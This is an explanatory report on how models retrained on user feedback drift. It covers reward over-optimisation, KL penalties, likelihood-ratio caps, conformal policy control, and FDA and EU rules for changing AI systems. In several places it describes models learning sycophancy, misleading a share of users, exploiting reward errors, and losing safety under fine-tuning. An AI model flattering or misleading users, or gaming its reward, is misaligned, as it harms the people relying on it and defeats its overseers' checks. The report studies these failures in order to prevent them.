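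Larger proxies and more data reduced over-optimisation. In these experiments, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping training earlier, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* sampling, so a developer can't use the same KL limit for both methods.

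Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging their outputs.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable gain:

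$$\text{gain}\;\approx\;\text{constant}\times\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL budget. A budget much larger than log *M* risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log *M* by half, so the budget can also rise by about half, and the best gain by about 22%. A company that collects a hundred times as many clicks can therefore justify only a little more drift.

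In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on data fit the results well, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing replies, so they did not test the rule in actual training.

Fresh feedback can also delay the decline. If a developer divides the same total distance into *k* stages and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts, under simplifying assumptions, a gain of *b* × *d* × log *k*. This supports Cursor's preference for recent data. But their experiment covers only the gap between the proxy and the judge it imitates. If the judge is a user who likes flattery, a new reward model will predict that user's approval more accurately but still reward flattery.

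### Large rewards for almost no drift

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit can fail completely when extreme errors in the reward are too common. They treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, which has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the error has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily large proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while being no better for users than that model.

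Suppose a reply from the trusted model has a 1/*t*² probability of a reward error larger than *t*, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a million replies. A policy that produces them once in a thousand replies raises its average reward by at least 1 while drifting less than 0.007 nats from the trusted model. More extreme errors allow the same gain with less drift. If the policy produces errors above a million once in a million replies, its average reward still rises by at least 1, but the drift is less than 0.00002 nats.

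This no longer works when the errors have a light tail. If the probability of an error larger than *t* is e⁻ᵗ, a gain of 1 requires a divergence of about 0.7 nats with errors above 10 and about 0.9 nats with errors above 100. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. They doubt that errors are unrelated to true value in practice.

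The researchers examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and both mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for text that would get an unusually high reward from the larger one. A policy that produced the best text they found in 1% of its responses would have moved more than 13 nats from the reference model and gained less than 0.03 reward points, so a KL limit would have made this hack pointless. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may never find them.

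A bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. A thumbs-up counts as 1 at most, but time spent in an app or the number of messages can reach extreme values for a few users. A developer who rewards such a measure could cap it, as the Oralytics team capped brushing quality at 180 seconds.

### A small average can hide a complete change

Even with a bounded reward, a limit on average KL divergence can still allow serious harm. Suppose the old model gave a harmful reply with probability 0.001, and in 2% of contexts the new model always gives it. In those contexts, the KL divergence is log(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats. If nothing else changes, the average over all contexts is only 0.14 nats.

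By comparison, asking the old model for two replies and keeping the better one gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. By this measure, going from almost never harming 2% of users to always harming them is therefore a smaller change than picking the better of two replies. A limit of 1 nat would allow the same change in about 14% of contexts. A model like the chatbot that learned to mislead 2% of its simulated users could pass such a limit. Measuring KL separately for each group of users would help only if somebody had thought of the right groups.

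### Drift from ordinary fine-tuning

Alignment can also shift when nobody is training on user approval. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics and coding and measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusals, truthfulness and sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers moved them by 1.53 points.

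With supervised fine-tuning, improvements were about as common as declines, and changes ranged from a 26-point loss to an 18-point gain. A small average shift in alignment scores can therefore hide large changes too.

The researchers then added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning for two of the models. They counted a score as shifted if a statistical test indicated that it had changed by more than five points.

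| Weight of the KL penalty | Average change in points | Shifted scores, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change but also reduced some of the improvements. Stopping training early is unlikely to be enough, because much of the drift can appear by the time the model has learned the task. Reinforcement learning preserved alignment better, but its reward came from answers that software could check. Flattery can't earn reward from a program that checks arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that training on user approval would preserve alignment as well.

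Safety can decline even when the training data is harmless. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 ordinary instructions with example answers. When the examples were chosen at random, the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for a Qwen model and from 3.2% to 9.8% for a Llama model.

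Some examples did far more damage than others. The success rates reached 18.4% and 15.1% with the examples that had the largest effect on the model's weights, but only 5.8% and 4.9% with examples near the middle of the range. The most damaging examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, such as classification, which clashed with the models' tendency to answer at length.

Filtering out the examples that would change the weights most is an easy precaution, but in a system that learns from users, it may remove the corrections the model most needs.

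These experiments also suggest that a single KL budget may not work for every model. Within each model, more attacks succeeded when KL divergence from the original was higher. But the Llama model trained on the most forceful examples had a divergence of 0.14, and 15.1% of attacks on it succeeded, while the Qwen model trained on moderate examples had a higher divergence of 0.17, and only 5.8% succeeded.

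### A cap on the likelihood ratio

A stricter rule limits every reply in every context instead of the average:

$$\pi(a\mid x)\le\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }a$$

Because the cap lets the probability of each reply rise at most β-fold, the total probability of harmful replies can also rise at most β-fold. If the old model gives harmful replies 0.1% of the time and β is 10, the new rate is at most 1%. The limit applies in each context separately, so in the example above the harmful reply could reach 1% in the affected contexts instead of 100%. The cap also keeps the KL divergence in every context to at most log β, which is 2.3 nats here.

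The same rule limits improvements. If the old model corrected mistaken users 1% of the time, the new one can correct them at most 10% of the time. The cap also offers less protection if the old model already behaved badly. If the old model flattered people in 20% of its replies, the new one could flatter them in every reply and stay within the tenfold cap.

The baseline also has to stay fixed, because small changes that are each within the limit can add up to a large one. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, penalises distance from a recent version of the model, which limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the trusted model.

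A fixed cap is also stricter per token for longer replies. If a 200-token reply may become at most ten times as likely, the probability of each token can rise by only about 1.2% on average. An otherwise good model could exceed that just by changing its style.

### Conformal policy control

A developer usually knows how much harm would be acceptable but not which value of β would keep harm within that limit. *Conformal policy control* (Prinster et al., ICML 2026) calculates β from data. Conformal methods use held-out examples to set a threshold, with a guarantee that holds even if the data is limited and the underlying model is wrong.

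1. The developer starts with a safe policy, a new policy and a risk tolerance α, the highest acceptable average loss. If the loss is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, α is a rate of harm.
2. They collect calibration data, which consists of replies from the safe policy and the loss for each. These records play no part in training.
3. For a given β, the software caps the new policy's probabilities at β times the safe policy's, then scales them up so that they add up to 100% again.
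4. It estimates the harm from this capped policy by weighting the calibration records with likelihood ratios. To be cautious, it adds one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest weight it expects.
5. It begins with a very small β, which practically reproduces the safe policy, and raises it step by step. It keeps the last value before the estimate exceeds α.
6. In use, the new policy drafts a reply, and the software accepts or rejects the draft at random, with probabilities that produce the capped policy. After a rejection, the new policy drafts another reply.

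The condition in steps 4 and 5 is

$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\ell_i+\tilde w_{\max}B\le\alpha$$

where ℓ is the loss in each record, *B* is the worst possible loss, and the weights *w̃* add up to 1.

An invented example with three possible replies and β = 10 shows what the cap does.

| Reply | Safe policy | New policy | After the cap | After scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 90% | 50% | 50% | 54.9% |
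| Detailed | 9.9% | 40% | 40% | 44.0% |
| Harmful | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 1.1% |

The software accepts every brief or detailed draft and one in ten harmful drafts. It does not need to detect harm at this stage, because the two policies' probabilities determine the chance of acceptance. Users get most of the change towards detailed replies, and the system redrafts 9% of the time.

Conformal policy control accepts a value of β only if every smaller value also passed. This search order helps it avoid picking a policy that looks safe only by chance, and the imaginary bad record adds a safety margin.

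This margin depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 calibration records that have an average weight of 1, an imaginary record with a weight of 10 adds about one percentage point to the estimated rate of harm, and one with a weight of 100 adds about nine. A policy that moves further from the trusted model therefore needs more calibration data, even if none of the records contains any harm.

Scaling the probabilities up can weaken the cap much more than in the table. Suppose that in some context the new policy gives a harmful reply 99% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time, while the old policy gave the harmful one 0.1% of the time. A tenfold cap reduces the harmful reply's probability to 1%, the same as the safe one's, so after scaling up, half the replies are harmful. The harmful reply has a weight of 500, and with 1,000 records the margin would rise to 33 points. The software would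 choose a smaller β only if the sample it used to estimate the largest weight included such a case.

A developer could avoid this by answering with the old model after a rejection instead of drafting again. No reply would then be more than β + 1 times as likely as under the old model, in any context. The calibration would have to use this modified policy's probabilities.

### What the experiments tested

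The first experiment tested the method's statistical foundation on medical questions. The software filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo answers that had been split into separate claims, removing claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept this share at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more. The method filtered finished answers, so it didn't control how the model wrote them.

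The second experiment applied policy control to *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to learn from. It used three datasets, covering a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use, and counted some choices as violations. The method kept violations at the tolerated 20% while prediction errors fell, and in some cases the predictions were better than without the limit.

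The third experiment is closest to retraining a chatbot. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design, then trained on the results of each round. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method kept the share of invalid proposals near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences.

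These results show that limiting risk need not slow learning. But an invalid sequence only wastes a test, so a tolerance of 60% can be sensible, while a chatbot developer might want harm below 0.1%. The researchers did not try the method on a chatbot that learns from real users.

### What the guarantee requires

With exact weights, the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

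where ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single calibration record. If α is 5%, *B* is 1 and ε is 0.01, the limit is just under 6%. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations, which the proof does not strictly cover.

The guarantee requires a baseline policy whose true rate of harm is within α. Any such policy will work, including a very cautious one. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was reportedly sycophantic too, so it might not have qualified as a baseline under a strict limit on flattery.

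The method also requires the environment to stay the same. It corrects for changes in the model's behaviour but not for changes in its users. Prinster and colleagues say developers may need to recalibrate after users change.

Harm must also be measurable, and thumbs-down clicks are not enough to measure it, because users who enjoy being misled won't click thumbs-down. Finally, the guarantee covers the expected loss, which is an average and can stay low even when a small group is seriously harmed.

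A Seldonian test instead limits the probability that an unacceptable policy will pass to at most δ. Suppose a developer repeated the whole process 100 times with fresh data and a harm limit of 1%. If 90 of the resulting policies caused harm 0.5% of the time and ten caused it 5.5% of the time, the average would be exactly 1%. This would meet the conformal standard, although ten of the policies would be well over the limit. If 95 policies caused harm 0.9% of the time and five caused it 50% of the time, a Seldonian guarantee with δ = 5% would hold, but the average would be about 3.4%.

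The expected-loss guarantee is easier to keep over many updates. If each of a year's 1,750 updates has an expected rate of harm of at most 1%, the year as a whole does too, with no need to divide an error rate among the updates. Conformal policy control can also make a risky model usable by holding it closer to the safe one, whereas a Seldonian test can only approve or reject it. For severe and irreversible harm, the high-probability guarantee is probably better, combined with a separate limit on how bad the worst outcome can be.

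### Evidence and situations

KL penalties and ratio caps do not depend on how much evidence supports a change. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method for learning from stored data, lets the policy change only where the data is plentiful. If an action appears in the data fewer than a set number of times in a given situation, the new policy must give it the same probability there as the old one.

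Suppose doctors treat a condition with drug A 60% of the time, drug B 35% and drug C 5%, and the records contain only four uses of C. With a threshold of 20 uses, the new policy must keep C at 5% but may divide the other 95% between A and B in any proportion. This would prevent a sepsis algorithm from favouring a treatment because a few patients happened to do well on it. The method is harder to use for chatbots because the same conversation rarely occurs twice, so developers would have to decide which conversations are similar enough to count together.

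Another approach penalizes changes in "state occupancy", which is how often a policy reaches each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues, cited by Kwa and colleagues, proposed this penalty and showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective.

The difference matters when small changes add up over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot ends its replies a little more invitingly, and the chance that a user continues after each turn rises from 90% to 95%. The average conversation doubles from 10 turns to 20, and the share that reaches 50 turns rises from about 0.6% to 8%. Each reply has hardly changed, but many more people have long conversations, where OpenAI says its safeguards can degrade.

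A penalty on situations could count that change directly if the developer has it measure conversation length. But the penalty would not solve the problem of heavy-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL divergence has the same weakness when a developer applies it to situations instead of actions.

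## Rules for medical devices that change after approval

A company that tests its own updates can also ignore the results, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about HH. Makers of medical devices have less freedom, because a regulator must authorise the product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Important changes generally require a new submission.

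This works for a scanner, but *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. A company that retrained its software every week might need to file 52 submissions a year. If it didn't file them, patients would rely on software that no regulator had examined.

The FDA's solution is the *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), then replaced it with a new version under the same title (2025). The three parts of a plan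 are the same in both versions.

### The three parts of a plan

**The description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They might include retraining on more data of the same kind or supporting a new camera model. The device has to keep its original intended use.

**The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer chooses the statistical tests and pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against the kind of gradual decline described earlier for ContaCT. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat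 the test if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test is reasonable after a technical fault, but each repeat gives the version another chance to pass by luck.

**The impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The FDA's advice is not binding, and manufacturers can propose a different approach. But once the FDA has authorised a plan for a device, selling a version that departs from the plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

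### A hospital alarm

One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Its plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new version detects more than 88%. If the new version detects 89% of 1,000 test cases, the lower 95% confidence bound is about 87.4%, so it fails. If it detects 89% of 4,000 cases, the bound is about 88.2%, so it passes.

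In a second scenario, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. It wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data was not used in training. The developers also checked that it was not unacceptably worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

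### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software changes the model automatically. It says such plans are more complex, suggests setting clear boundaries on what the software may change, and recommends that manufacturers discuss the plans with the agency beforehand. The plan must state how often updates will happen and whether every device will get the same update.

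If versions will differ between hospitals, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify the differences. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, to improve it for patients with a particular medical condition at different sites. It tests the new version against patients' outcomes and installs it only at the sites where it applies. If the company has to judge the recommendations by a standard other than the one in the plan, it needs a new submission.

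Local versions add to the problem of repeated testing, since ten hospitals that each update their own version monthly would produce 120 versions a year. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will avoid bias if they reuse test data, but the 2024 text sets no limit on the total error rate across updates.

### How common the plans are

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the FDA's three parts and a way of notifying users.

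*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone: 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. If both counts used the same definitions, only 15 of the other 626 devices in Dabek's sample would have plans, which seems unlikely, so the researchers probably counted different things. By either count, most devices have no plan.

Continuous learning seems to be rarer still. According to *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for overseeing adaptive medical AI, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation, and any later change requires controlled testing. In all six of the FDA's own examples, too, the manufacturer makes a change and tests it before releasing it.

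### What regulators see after approval

A locked model can still get worse if patients or equipment change. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. Suppose a hospital has 200 emergencies a year and its alarm's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. The alarm would miss about 2.5 emergencies a month instead of 1.7. Each miss would look like an ordinary error, so staff could easily overlook the trend.

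Evidence from before approval is often limited too. The software vendor IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* cites a review of 691 devices that found reported patient health outcomes for fewer than 1%. Manufacturers eventually recalled 5.8% of the devices, mostly because of software defects. Recalls only cover problems that somebody found, so we don't know how many went unnoticed.

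*From Bench to Bedside* describes draft FDA guidance from 2025 that discusses monitoring deployed devices for changes in their data. The FDA also suggests questions for a change control plan, such as how the manufacturer will track adverse events for each update, how it will notice a decline in a subgroup of patients, and when it will return devices to an earlier version.

### The European rules

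The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for "high-risk" AI systems. Before selling one, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the company determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

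*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this documentation must be. The FDA's plan is the most developed model available, but a company can't be sure that a European assessor will accept the same level of detail.

Article 15 requires companies to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, doctors might test only the patients whom an algorithm flags for a disease. The records would then contain few cases among the other patients, and a version trained on those records would flag patients like them even less often.

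As of late 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed in July, amended the Act, and the rules now take effect in stages. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management.

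| Part of the AI Act | Whom or what it covers | Applies from | Includes Articles 15 and 43? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | All AI systems | February 2025 | No |
| General-purpose models | Developers of large language models | August 2025 | No |
| High-risk uses | Systems for hiring, education, credit and similar decisions | December 2027 | Yes |
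| High-risk products | AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | August 2028 | Yes |

The last row could still change. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that lawmakers kept medical devices under the high-risk rules in their May 2026 agreement. MedTech Europe, an industry body, had wanted companies to meet these requirements through existing medical device law (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) analyses a separate proposal to move medical devices to a section of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply directly. TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies, was still warning against that move in September (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

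A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it learns from its users. Its underlying language model comes under the chapter on general-purpose models, which has no equivalent of Article 43's provision for changes determined in advance. The chatbot could become high-risk if its provider intended it for one of the uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, such as sorting job applications. A chatbot that learned to exploit dependent users might break the ban on harmful manipulation, but the ban does not require a company to test each update before release.

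US device law doesn't cover general chatbots either, unless the developer intends them for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment.

### What a plan would have required of OpenAI

If a regulator had required a plan for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI would have had to list the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a planned change, probably with a maximum weight. Adding that reward under a plan that covered only retraining with the existing rewards would have required a new review.

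The protocol could have set a limit on sycophancy and required OpenAI to test the finished model against it, with user memory switched on. OpenAI would have compared HH with an older reference version as well as with its predecessor, GG. If HH had exceeded the limit, it would have failed even with good A/B test results.

The impact assessment might have helped most, because it would at least have required someone to consider, before the release, whether the separately tested changes could together cause sycophancy.

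All this depends on the plan covering sycophancy. OpenAI wasn't testing for it and might have left it out. An outside reviewer would have had good reason to ask about it, since flattery is an obvious risk of rewarding a model for users' approval. But if nobody had asked, HH could have passed every test in the plan. The testers who had doubts could have stopped it only if the plan gave them that authority.

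A plan would also have made the later decision to release GPT-5.1 clearer, because OpenAI would have had to say beforehand how much worse on emotional reliance it would let the model get.

### Cost, speed and unlisted harms

Such rules are expensive to follow. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only allowed more time. Cost might also be a reason there are few FDA plans, though Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained them, and could not identify what was holding others back. For a loop like Cursor's, the paperwork would be manageable because one plan can cover many rounds of the same kind of retraining. Testing every checkpoint to a strict standard would cost far more than the paperwork.

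Plans may slow down repairs, depending on what they contain. The surgeons' white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory review could delay improvements that would help patients. Unexpected problems are harder to plan for. If OpenAI had needed permission to change ChatGPT's system prompt, the flattering version would have kept running for longer. A plan could avoid such a delay by authorising certain emergency measures in advance, such as restoring an earlier version.

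Harms that nobody listed are a more serious problem, especially for chatbots. A hospital alarm has one purpose, so engineers can think of most of the ways it might fail. People use chatbots for homework, legal questions and grief, so no list will cover everything that could go wrong.

A developer could treat any large, unexplained change in behaviour as a reason to pause, so that the plan depends less on its list, just as the alarm's unexpected ability to predict emergencies required a new review. Before a release, the developer could give the old and new models the same large sample of conversations and have people examine the replies that differed most. These reviewers would probably have noticed HH's flattery, but they could more easily miss harmful advice to a small group of users.
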